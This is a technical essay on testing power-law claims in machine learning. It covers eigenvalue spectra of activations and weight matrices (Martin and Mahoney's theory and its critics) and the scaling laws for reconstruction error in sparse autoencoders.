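An analyst can adapt the goodness-of-fit test by simulating whole matrices instead of individual eigenvalues. The analyst fits a power law to the spectrum, generates T random activation vectors from a covariance matrix with the fitted spectrum, and calculates the eigenvalues in the same way as for the real data. Repeating this many times shows how far a true power law would depart from a straight line at this sample size, because the simulated eigenvalues have the same repulsion and the same kind of bias as real ones. The simulation should reproduce heavy-tailed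 activations and dependence between tokens as far as possible, since both increase the sampling error.

As a separate step, statistical methods can correct for bias by using the known ratio of units to samples to estimate the true spectrum from the distorted one. For artificial networks, it is simpler to collect more tokens until the exponent stops changing. In a similar check, Jiang and colleagues found that the choice of images hardly affected their exponent once they used at least 2,000.

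The power law should also be tested against suitable alternatives, such as a broken power law, a shifted power law and an exponential spectrum. Pospisil and Pillow's result makes the broken power law the most obvious of these. It has two exponents and a break point, and it becomes a single power law when the exponents are equal. Comparing the two would also show whether an exponent near 1 applies to most of the spectrum or only to the ranks the analyst selected.

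Held-out data can decide between these curves without treating eigenvalues as independent draws. The analyst finds the perpendicular directions and fits each curve on one set of documents, then measures the variance v_n along each direction on other documents. If a curve predicts the value m_n at rank n, its score is the sum over all ranks of

ln m_n + v_n / m_n.

A lower score is better, and each term is smallest when the prediction equals the held-out variance. Apart from a constant and a factor of one half, the score is the negative log-likelihood per token under a normal distribution with the predicted variances. A poor fit at any rank raises the score, including at ranks that a hand-picked range would leave out. If a broken power law scored clearly better on held-out documents, a single exponent would not adequately summarize the spectrum, even if the straight line had an R² of 0.99.

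## Power-law tails in the eigenvalues of weight matrices

A network's activations change with its input, but its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training ends. Anyone with a copy of the network can therefore compute the eigenvalues of its weight matrices without any data. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed that in well-trained networks the largest of these eigenvalues follow a power law, and that the exponent predicts how well the network performs. In this literature, α is the density exponent, as in the standard procedure, not the slope of a rank plot.

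### Martin and Mahoney's theory

*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) studies the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is the weight matrix of one layer. Before training, the entries of W are random and the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which has a sharp upper limit (four times the mean eigenvalue for a large square matrix). Any long upper tail must therefore come from training.

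In small, older networks, they found that a few large eigenvalues had moved above this limit while the rest still looked random. In AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large network they examined, no clear edge separated the random part from the rest, and the spectrum had a heavy tail. They arranged these shapes into phases of training, from "random-like" to "heavy-tailed". In a final, unhealthy phase called "rank collapse", one or a few eigenvalues dominate the matrix. They explain these patterns by arguing that training itself acts as regularisation, meaning that it keeps the network from merely memorising its data.

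Their main experiment used a small version of AlexNet that classified photographs. As they reduced the batch size (the number of images per training step) from 500 to 2, the eigenvalue spectra went from random-like to heavy-tailed and accuracy on new images rose. But the batch size may have affected the tail and the accuracy separately.

Martin and Mahoney's follow-up, *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019), compares trained matrices with random ones whose entries have power-law tails. Suppose the chance of an entry larger than x falls as x^(−μ). An exceptionally large entry w produces an eigenvalue of about w², so the survival exponent of the largest eigenvalues is μ/2 and their density exponent is α = 1 + μ/2. In very large matrices, these relations hold only if μ is below 4, or α below 3, because otherwise no single entry is large enough to stand out. The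 comparison is only an analogy, since trained matrices can have heavy-tailed spectra without heavy-tailed entries. The paper claims a power law only within a bounded range of eigenvalues.

According to *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026), the theory's practical rule is that most layers of a well-trained network have an α between 2 and 6, with lower values indicating overfitting and higher values indicating underfitting. The main evidence that spectral measures predict model quality is a 2021 study by Martin, Peng and Mahoney. It found that several of these measures, averaged over layers, strongly predicted the quality of image models within the same group, according to *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026), which Mahoney co-wrote. One of the measures is α multiplied by the logarithm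 of the largest eigenvalue.

### How the tool fits the exponent

Martin and Mahoney's software, WeightWatcher, calculates these measures. Mason-Williams and colleagues, who used it in their measurements, say it fits the power law in the standard way, setting a threshold for each layer's eigenvalues with the KS rule and then estimating α by maximum likelihood. Users can average α over all the layers to get one number for the network.

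Mason-Williams and colleagues also applied the fit to 10,000 random, untrained matrices of size 512 × 512. The estimates of α ranged from 3.5 to 56.6, with a median of 9.0, and 16.6% fell between 2 and 6. An α between 2 and 6 in a single layer is therefore weak evidence that training has shaped that layer.

Exponents in the good range also imply short tails. The largest of n values from a power law is typically about n^(1/(α−1)) times the threshold. With 50 eigenvalues in the tail, the largest is about 50 times the threshold for α = 2, but only 3.7 times for α = 4 and 2.2 times for α = 6. Many distributions look alike over such narrow ranges.

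### An earlier test

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, looked for a flat stretch in the Hill plots of four networks and found none in three of them. In the fourth, the image classifier VGG19, the tail became steeper, with a survival exponent of about 1 at intermediate eigenvalues and about 2 at the largest.

Thamm and colleagues also ran the bootstrap test with 2,500 synthetic data sets. For the VGG19 layer, p was 0.059. They counted this as a pass, but it would fail under Clauset and colleagues' limit of 0.1. A power law with cutoff fitted that layer better. Across a wider set of eight spectra, the test rejected the power law in six. Thamm and colleagues concluded that the exponent is a "heuristic tool" for describing spectra and not a property of the tail.

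Their other measurements confirm that the eigenvalues of a trained matrix repel one another. After they rescaled the singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues) so that their density was uniform, the gaps between neighbours followed the distribution expected for random matrices. In that distribution, 0.8% of gaps are smaller than a tenth of the average gap, compared with 9.5% for independent values. Repulsion makes the bootstrap test reject too rarely, so it does not explain the rejections.

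### One hundred small networks

Mason-Williams and colleagues used likelihood ratios to compare the power law with alternative distributions. They trained 100 networks, each with five hidden layers of 512 units, to recognise handwritten digits. The networks reached an average accuracy of 96.8%, and each layer's average α was between 3.8 and 4.8, within the good range.

A layer with 512 eigenvalues has few in its tail, so the eigenvalues of each layer were pooled over all 100 networks. This gave 51,200 values for each of the first five weight matrices and 1,000 for the last, which has only ten per network. The table shows the normalised log-likelihood ratios. Negative ratios favour the rival distribution over the power law, and absolute values above about 2 are significant at the 5% level.

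| Weight matrix | Lognormal | Stretched exponential | Power law with cutoff | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.8 | −3.2 | −5.0 | +6.8 |
| 2 | −5.5 | −5.9 | −5.3 | +7.5 |
| 3 | −5.8 | −6.2 | −5.5 | +7.6 |
| 4 | −6.0 | −6.4 | −5.8 | +7.1 |
| 5 | −5.1 | −5.5 | −4.8 | +8.2 |
| 6 | −4.7 | −4.9 | −9.1 | −9.1 |

The negative signs alone mean little, because the three heavier-tailed alternatives contain the power law as a limiting case and so almost always fit at least as well. The size of the ratios matters more. If the data came from a power law, the tail would have to bend by nearly eight standard errors by chance to give a lognormal ratio of −3.8. The pooled tails of the first five matrices are therefore heavier than an exponential but bend downwards. The last matrix is a poor test because it has only ten eigenvalues, which leaves almost no tail to fit.

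Pooling could have created part of the bend. If each network followed a power law with the same exponent but a different threshold, only some networks would contribute to the low end of the pooled tail. The pooled density would be too shallow there, and a lognormal could fit the result. Setting the pooled threshold above every network's own threshold would avoid this problem. Pooling different exponents bends the tail the other way, which a lognormal cannot fit. A likelihood ratio for each network, with a bootstrap that resamples whole networks, would show whether the bend exists within individual networks.

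### Layers of larger models

Mason-Williams and colleagues then tested every layer of five larger models separately: the image classifiers ResNet34 and ViT (a vision transformer), and the language models GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-1B. The table gives the number of layers in which a comparison was significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Layers | Lognormal better | Stretched exponential better | Power law with cutoff better | Exponential better | Power law better than exponential |
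|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 37 | 10 | 10 | 14 or 17 | 4 | 4 |
| ViT | 50 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-2 | 49 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 145 | 0 | 3 | 18 | 0 | 14 |
| Pythia-1B | 64 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Some of the published counts disagree. For ResNet34, the cutoff comparison lists 17 layers that favour the rival and 23 that are inconclusive, a total of 40, but the network has only 37. The printed percentage corresponds to 14 layers favouring the rival, which would bring the total to 37. The section on computing resources gives 43 layers for ViT and 45 for GPT-2, instead of 50 and 49. The larger totals match the architectures, which have twelve blocks with four matrices each, plus two other layers in ViT and one in GPT-2.

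The power law did not fit any layer better than the lognormal did, which would be expected even if every layer followed an exact power law. It fitted three layers better than the stretched exponential did, probably because the software restricted the stretched exponential's parameters or stopped searching for its best fit too early.

The comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive for 325 of the 345 layers, as expected with short tails. The test can need more than 1,000 values in the tail to clearly favor a distribution that fits only slightly better than the power law, but no weight matrix in GPT-2 has more than 768 non-zero eigenvalues, and the threshold excludes some of them. An inconclusive result therefore doesn't refute the power law.

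The inconclusive results do not support the theory either. In 302 layers, the test could not distinguish the power law from an exponential, which is not heavy-tailed. For most layers of these models, likelihood ratios provide no clear evidence of a heavy tail, let alone of a power law.

The 20 layers where Vuong's test favoured the lognormal, half of them in ResNet34, probably have tails that bend downwards. If a power law were true, the test would favour an unrestricted lognormal at this level in only about one large sample in 20,000. The cutoff results are mixed, with 18 wins for the cutoff in GPT-2 Large and two in Pythia-1B. If the software used the usual test for nested models, chance alone would produce about four to seven wins in GPT-2 Large and two or three in Pythia-1B.

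### Changing the exponent but not the function

Mason-Williams and colleagues also tested whether the exponent reflects what a network does, and one of their arguments is exact. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number b and dividing the next layer's by b leaves the output the same. This multiplies the largest eigenvalue of the first matrix by b², so measures that include it, such as α times its logarithm, can take any value. Averaging over layers fixes this for the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, because the changes in the two layers cancel, although the researchers say averaging does not help.

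The exponent α depends only on ratios of eigenvalues, so this rescaling does not affect it. To change α, they replaced the weights of one layer at a time, either with the layer's values from before training or with fresh random values. Earlier work had shown that some layers, called robust, tolerate this. In the small networks, restoring the pre-training values of the third, fourth or fifth weight matrix lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points and left about 96% of the predictions unchanged, but many of the resulting exponents were far above 6. Fresh random values in any layer reduced accuracy to roughly chance, but the exponents were spread in much the same way, so they could not be used to tell which replacements had damaged the network.

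In the larger models, they replaced layers with fresh random values. The table averages the results over all layers of a given type.

| Model and layer type | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average α of the new layer | Share with α from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, attention input | 79.1% | 77.8% | 18.0 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 Large, attention input | 43.9% | 43.6% | 22.9 | 0% |
| Pythia-1B, attention input | 47.7% | 41.6% | 33.6 | 0% |
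| ResNet34, downsampling | 73.3% | 15.8% | 6.8 | 43% |

The function is only approximately preserved, and the loss in Pythia-1B is substantial. The result is also weaker evidence against the network-average α than against the α of single layers. ViT's average α over 50 layers is 4.29, and replacing one layer with a random one whose α is 18 raises it only to about 4.56. The average stays in the good range, and accuracy barely changes.

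The experiments on whole networks are a better test of the average. Any weight matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values and U and V contain the directions they apply to. Mason-Williams and colleagues fixed Σ so that every layer's α stayed within one of three ranges (2 to 6, 10 to 12, or 18 to 20), and trained only the directions. They report no meaningful difference in accuracy between the three groups. Fixing the spectrum lowered accuracy, since the group with the highest exponents reached 90.2%, compared with 96.8% for ordinary training.

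In another experiment, they started every singular value at 1 and trained all three factors. Accuracy reached 97.5% with an average α of 34.5, far outside the good range of 2 to 6. When they held the singular values at 1 and trained only the directions, accuracy still reached 95.5%, so good performance on this task does not require an exponent in that range.

They also found that a network's α before training largely determines its α afterwards, and they attribute the common range of 2 to 6 partly to standard starting values. But networks that started with an average α between 1 and 3 failed to learn, perhaps because a few directions dominated their matrices. The whole-network experiments all used small networks and handwritten digits, so they do not show how much the exponent matters in language models.

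### The exponent as a summary of shape

Defenders of the theory can reply that α may be a useful summary of a spectrum's shape even if no exact power law exists. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) takes this position on random matrix theory more generally. It accepts that trained weights are not truly random but calls random matrix theory a useful descriptive framework. Wilson and colleagues also state that the theory allows a power law with cutoff, so a better fit for that distribution does not contradict it.

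This reply answers the objection from the likelihood ratios, because an exponent can be an informative summary even if the eigenvalues do not follow a power law. It does not explain how networks with very different exponents can perform equally well. At most, it justifies claiming a correlation between exponent and performance among networks trained in similar ways. Mason-Williams and colleagues do not rule out such a correlation because, unlike the 2021 study, they did not rank published models from the same family.

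Wilson and colleagues offer a version that needs no exponent. Their measure is derived from Bayesian statistics and, apart from a constant, equals half the logarithm of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean divided by their geometric mean. It increases as the eigenvalues of the final layer spread out, and lower values should indicate better models. The distribution they use to explain it has the upper tail

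p(x) ∝ x^(κ/(2γ) − 1 + κ/2) · e^(−βx),

where γ is the ratio of the matrix's dimensions and κ and β are fitted. This tail falls exponentially, so it is not heavy in the statistical sense, although it can look heavy over a limited range if β is small.

The rank correlation between the measure and accuracy was −0.71 across a large collection of image models, −0.66 across six Pythia models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models. With so few models, the last two correlations have p-values of about 0.18 and 0.10, and larger models in each family tend to perform better anyway. The measure did not correlate with accuracy for vision transformers or for models with dropout before the final layer. Wilson and colleagues also had to set one parameter using the epoch with the lowest test error when they tracked image models during training.

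The networks with all singular values equal to 1 are also a problem for this measure, because they have the lowest (best) possible score before any training, when their accuracy is at chance, and keep it as accuracy rises to 95.5%. Wilson and colleagues assume a network that already fits its training data, which excludes the untrained case. A good score is therefore informative only if we know something about how the network was trained, so it is less useful for judging an unfamiliar model from its weights alone.

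Some applications depend on the power law itself, so the defence does not cover them. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Early-stopping for Transformer model training*, use a power-law fit to decide when to stop training small translation models. They fit the eigenvalues of one attention matrix, which has at most 400, and call the tail heavy if the power law fits better than an exponential, the only alternative they test. Their rule is to stop training when the KS distance D is furthest below a critical value C/√n, where n is the number of eigenvalues in the tail and C is a constant. But both D and the critical value tend to shrink as 1/√n, so the gap between them can widen just because a higher fitted threshold leaves fewer eigenvalues in the tail.

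## Power-law curves for dictionary size and reconstruction error

Larger sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations more accurately, and several teams have fitted power laws to reconstruction error as a function of dictionary size (the number of latents). These scaling laws relate two quantities rather than describing a probability distribution, so the tests for distributions do not apply to them. Testing them requires a model of how measured errors scatter around the curve, a comparison with other curve shapes, a confidence interval for the exponent, and a check of the curve's predictions at dictionary sizes left out of the fit.

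### The formula from GPT-4 autoencoders

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to autoencoders of many sizes trained on activations from GPT-4. It gives the error L as a function of the number of latents n and the number k that fire on each token:

L(n, k) = exp(a + b·ln k + c·ln n + d·ln k·ln n) + exp(e + f·ln k),

with a = −0.50, b = 0.26, c = −0.017, d = −0.042, e = −1.32 and f = −0.085. An error of 1 means that the autoencoder does no better than always predicting the average activation. For a fixed k, the formula reduces to

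L = A · n^(−β) + B, with β = 0.017 + 0.042 · ln k.

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second, B, is a floor that no number of latents removes.

Take k = 32 and n = 2^20, about a million latents. The shrinking term is 0.157 and the floor is 0.199, so the total error is 0.356 and the floor makes up 56% of it. The exponent β is 0.163, but the slope of the total error on logarithmic axes is only

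β · (shrinking term) / (total error) = 0.163 × 0.157 / 0.356 ≈ 0.07.

Doubling the dictionary lowers the total error by about 5%, whereas a pure power law with the same exponent would lower it by 11%. Reducing the error to 0.25 would take about a billion latents.

As k increases from 16 to 128, the formula's exponent rises from 0.13 to 0.22 and its floor falls from 0.21 to 0.18. Gao and colleagues restrict the formula to small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions in the activations.

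The formula describes autoencoders trained until their error stops improving. The number of tokens this takes grew roughly as n^0.65 for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues point out that such slow growth must eventually end, since each latent would otherwise receive almost no training signal. They also measured the lowest error reached with a given amount of computation, which followed a power law except in the smallest autoencoders. They consider this measure less principled because a larger dictionary can more easily reach a low error without having better latents. With k fixed, autoencoders for larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error, and the exponent was worse.

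Gao and colleagues did not initially expect a floor, but adding one improved their fits substantially. They suggest that some of the activation is unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary can hardly compress. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on pure Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions. The error fell with an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small. At an exponent of 0.04, the error drops by only 15% when the dictionary becomes 64 times larger. This is hard to distinguish from a constant over the widths that are practical to train, so the fitted floor may be a second, very slow power law.

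### Testing a power-law curve

The usual error model assumes that the measured error is the curve's value multiplied by a random factor close to 1. Least squares on the logarithms then estimates the parameters. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026) applies this method to machine-learning models of the forces between atoms. It averages repeated training runs of the same size, then fits a power law with a floor. Using logarithms makes the deviations relative, so the large errors of the smallest runs do not dominate the fit. The 95% interval for each parameter runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of its resampled values, which keeps the correlations between parameters and allows asymmetric intervals.

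Those correlations matter because a higher floor can offset a steeper exponent. The next table treats the formula at k = 32 as exact. Each row is a power law with a different floor, chosen to give the same errors of 0.507 at 2^14 latents and 0.356 at 2^20.

| Floor | Exponent β | Error at 2^17 latents | Error at 2^30 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.085 | 0.425 | 0.197 |
| 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.423 | 0.218 |
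| 0.199 (formula) | 0.163 | 0.419 | 0.250 |
| 0.250 | 0.214 | 0.415 | 0.274 |

In the middle of this 64-fold range, the four curves differ from the formula by at most 1.4%. A straight line fitted to the seven widths from 2^14 to 2^20 has an R² of 0.998, even though the floor accounts for more than half of the error at the largest width. The curves can be told apart within this range only if the scatter between repeated training runs is well below 1%.

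The curves are easier to tell apart at widths not used in the fit. At 2^24 latents, the straight line predicts an error of 0.279 and the formula gives 0.299, a gap of 7%. Fitting each curve to the smaller widths and testing it on the largest can therefore reveal a floor that R² misses. Repeated runs also allow a goodness-of-fit check. If the residuals from a curve are clearly larger than the scatter between runs at the same width, the curve has the wrong shape.

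Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how unreliable extrapolation can be for the scaling laws of language models. These laws usually predict the loss as a floor plus one power law in the number of parameters and another in the number of training tokens. The standard fitting method minimises the differences between the logarithms of predicted and observed losses, gives outliers less weight, and starts the search from many points on a grid. Mlodozeniec and Frei applied it to four published sets of training runs and then searched for other parameters that fitted at least as well. Depending on the data set, the fits' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

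Poor optimisation caused part of the disagreement, since the standard fits missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. But on synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend replacing the single curve with the range of predictions from all near-optimal fits, and give an algorithm for computing guaranteed bounds on that range. The range does not include the uncertainty from training new models, or the possibility that the formula itself is wrong.

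Researchers often report too little for others to repeat such checks. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Forty-five gave a quantified law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve. Among those that stated the number of data points, most used fewer than 50. The survey found no consensus on how far beyond the data a fitted law remains accurate. Another survey, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025), reports that researchers validate their curves with goodness-of-fit measures, which give little evidence about widths outside the fitted range.

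### Text embeddings

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) fitted a power law without a floor. They used an OpenAI model to turn the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers into embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole text. They trained TopK autoencoders on each collection, with k from 16 to 128 and between 3,072 and 13,824 latents. The exponent was between 0.12 and 0.18 and increased with k, as in GPT-4. R² was above 0.93.

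The widths differ by a factor of only 4.5, and these exponents imply that the error falls by 17% to 24% over that range. If the true exponent were 0.30 and the floor made up half of the error in the middle of the range, the curve would have a slope of about 0.15 and would stay within 0.7% of a straight line. O'Neill and colleagues' measurements therefore cannot rule out a floor, and their exponents describe the slope only over these widths.

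### Fits at every layer

Zaher and colleagues used 844 autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google trained on its Gemma 2 language models. The autoencoders cover all 26 layers of the 2-billion-parameter model and all 42 layers of the 9-billion-parameter model. The researchers measured the error on 50,000 activations per layer and interpolated between autoencoders to compare errors at the same k.

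Most layers share only two autoencoder widths, and fitting a floor takes at least three, so Zaher and colleagues fitted a formula without a floor at every layer. They added the floor at three layers of each model, where up to seven widths were available. The table compares the three sets of exponents. For GPT-4, the slope without a floor is calculated from the formula between 16,384 and 65,536 latents.

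| Work | Activations | k | Exponent without a floor | Exponent with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 50 | 0.10 (calculated) | 0.18 |
| O'Neill and colleagues | text embeddings | 16 to 128 | 0.12 to 0.18 | not fitted |
| Zaher and colleagues | three layers of Gemma 2 2B | 50 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 0.38 to 0.40 |

In the smaller Gemma model, the three layers have almost the same exponent with a floor but very different ones without. The difference between the two exponents follows from the size of the floor. If the shrinking term at n latents is R(n), the slope between widths n₁ and n₂ is

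β − ln[(1 + B/R(n₂)) / (1 + B/R(n₁))] / ln(n₂/n₁).

Based on the table, the floor makes up about a third of the error at 16,000 latents in the layer with a slope of 0.23, and almost two thirds in the layer with a slope of 0.12. A low slope can therefore mean that most of the remaining error is floor, even if the rest shrinks at the usual rate.

Zaher and colleagues report that their slope five sixths of the way through the network is within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 exponent of 0.18 at the same relative depth. Their fit has no floor, while the GPT-4 fit does, and they give the missing floor as one reason for the gap. When both fits include a floor, the Gemma exponents are about twice the GPT-4 exponent.

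The measured slopes are precise, changing by only about 0.003 to 0.005 at a typical layer when measured on a different collection of text. But adding a floor to the fitted curve changed the exponent by 0.15 to 0.28, so a confidence interval that covers only sampling noise would miss almost all of the uncertainty.

Zaher and colleagues also compared the power law with a floor to three other shapes, including a sum of two power laws. The power law with a floor had the best Akaike score at five of the six layers. This is modest evidence for a true floor, because the sum of two power laws becomes a power law with a floor when one exponent is zero. When the two fit almost equally well, the sum scores worse because of the penalty for its extra parameter.

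The data at the largest widths are also doubtful. Before fitting, Zaher and colleagues removed points that were inconsistent with the formula, such as widths where the error rose, and kept 91% of the points. The removals were concentrated at the two largest widths, which matter most for estimating the floor. Google trained the autoencoders with a million latents on 16 billion tokens, but they needed about 60 billion if training time has to grow as n^0.65. Unfinished training raises the error at large widths, which can look like a floor.

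Zaher and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate experiment. They generated 150 artificial surfaces with 4 to 16 dimensions and varying curvature, then trained autoencoders of five widths on each under the same stopping rule. The autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. On curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions explained 82% of the variation in slope, while curvature was the better predictor of the error at the largest width. The proposed reason is that a combination of k directions lies in a flat space, and a curved surface bends away from that space however many latents there are. The largest width was only 4,096 latents, so its error is a proxy for the floor.

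In the Gemma models, curvature and dimension predicted the slopes of layers left out of the fit, with an R² of 0.83 in one model and 0.96 in the other. No formula based on depth alone had an R² above 0.2. This is good evidence that the slope reflects something about the activations. But the test held out layers, so it does not show whether the fitted curve holds at larger widths.

### From feature frequencies to a scaling law

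*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, derives a scaling law from the frequencies of features. In the simplest case, each feature is either present or absent and needs one latent. An autoencoder with N latents minimizes its error by learning the N most common features, so the remaining error is the combined frequency of the rest. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−s), with s above 1, the error falls as N^(−(s−1)).

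In 2023, Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark had made the same argument about whole language models. They assumed that a network learns discrete skills, called quanta, in order of how often the skills are useful. If skill frequencies follow a rank law, the network's loss follows a power law in its size. Michaud and colleagues use this to estimate s from published exponents for language models, a method they call highly speculative. The exponents are 0.07 in a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues and 0.34 in a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which would give s = 1.07 and s = 1.34. Li and colleagues show that the 2022 formula contains a floor and the 2020 formula does not, so part of the difference between the two exponents may come from the choice of formula.

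Some features have several dimensions. A feature for the days of the week, for example, might form a circle in the activations. Such a feature is called a feature manifold, and an autoencoder can keep lowering its error by covering the circle with more and more latents. Michaud and colleagues adapt a 2024 model by Brill, in which the error on a feature with m latents is m^(−β). The best allocation of N latents minimises the sum of p_i · m_i^(−β) over all features, where p_i is the frequency of feature i and m_i its number of latents. It follows in three steps:

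1. At the optimum, one more latent must lower the error equally for every feature. The gain is β · p_i · m_i^(−β−1), so m_i is proportional to p_i^(1/(1+β)), and hence to i^(−g) with g = s/(1+β).
2. If D features receive latents and the last of them receives one, then m_i = (D/i)^g, and N is D^g times the sum of i^(−g) from 1 to D.
3. If g is below 1, the sum grows as D^(1−g)/(1−g), so D is approximately (1 − g) · N. If g is above 1, the sum approaches a constant, so D grows as N^(1/g), which is N^((1+β)/s).

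Michaud and colleagues write s as 1 + α, which gives the exponent (1+β)/(1+α). The two cases meet at g = 1, where β = s − 1. The error falls as a power law whose exponent is the smaller of s − 1 and β, so the slope alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

Discovery may be slow even when it is proportional to N. With s = 1.05 and β = 0.1, the share 1 − g is 4.5%, so each new feature would eventually require about 22 latents.

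Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with s = 1.5 in which the most common feature was a manifold, whose error fell gradually as it got more latents, and every other feature was either present or absent. For β well below 0.5, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because most of the latents went to the manifold. These numbers are consistent with β of about 0.1. The manifold keeps gaining latents until one more would reduce error less than learning the next rare feature. If β is 0.1 and 3 million features have been found, this happens when the manifold has about 84 million latents.

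Whether real autoencoders behave this way depends on two unknown exponents. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial shapes to estimate β. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, low enough to cause the problem. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, as activations probably do, the error stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument that the problem does not arise in practice. Gemma Scope autoencoders also had few of the near-duplicate dictionary directions that would be expected if many latents covered the same manifold.

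To estimate s, they measured how often the latents of two Gemma Scope autoencoders fire. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the slope was −0.74 with 16,000 latents and −0.57 with 32,000. They convert this to an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, which appears to be a mistake. A frequency that falls as i^(−0.74) has s = 0.74, so α = s − 1 = −0.26. When s is below 1, any positive β exceeds s − 1, and the number of features discovered keeps pace with dictionary size. The corrected α removes this evidence for the harmful case, but it is only weak evidence for the harmless one, because covering a manifold splits a common feature into many rarer latents and flattens the measured slope. The slope also differs between the two dictionaries, which suggests that it depends partly on the autoencoder.

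### What a lognormal would change

For any very unequal distribution of frequencies, this model predicts that a larger dictionary learns rarer features, each addition lowers the error by less, and a manifold with a gradual error curve competes with rare features for latents. But the power-law form of the error, the sharp boundary at β = s − 1 and the growth rate of D require frequencies that follow a power law.

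Suppose instead that feature frequencies are lognormal, with a standard deviation of 1.3 in their logarithms, the value used above for firing frequencies. The table gives the slope of the error curve when every feature needs one latent, and the number of features found per latent when every feature is a manifold with β = 0.1.

| Share of all features found | Slope of the error curve | Features found per latent, β = 0.1 |
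|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 2.3% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 16% | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 0.28 |

The error curve steepens as the dictionary grows, because the number of features is finite and the rarest contribute very little, so it has no fixed exponent. Its slope is 0.17, close to the published exponents, only near one dictionary size. The two cases of the manifold model also merge, because the rank plot is shallow for common features, which favours discovery, and steep for rare ones, which favours adding latents to features already found. The number of features per latent declines gradually and never settles at a constant.

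Measured curves flatten as the dictionary grows, so a lognormal alone, which gives a steepening curve, does not explain them. A lognormal with an error floor might explain them. If the floor equals the combined error from all features before training, the slope of the total error stays between 0.13 and 0.21 while the dictionary grows tenfold, from 7% to 69% of the features. The floor's flattening nearly cancels the lognormal's steepening over that range, so the curve would look like a power law with an exponent of about 0.18.
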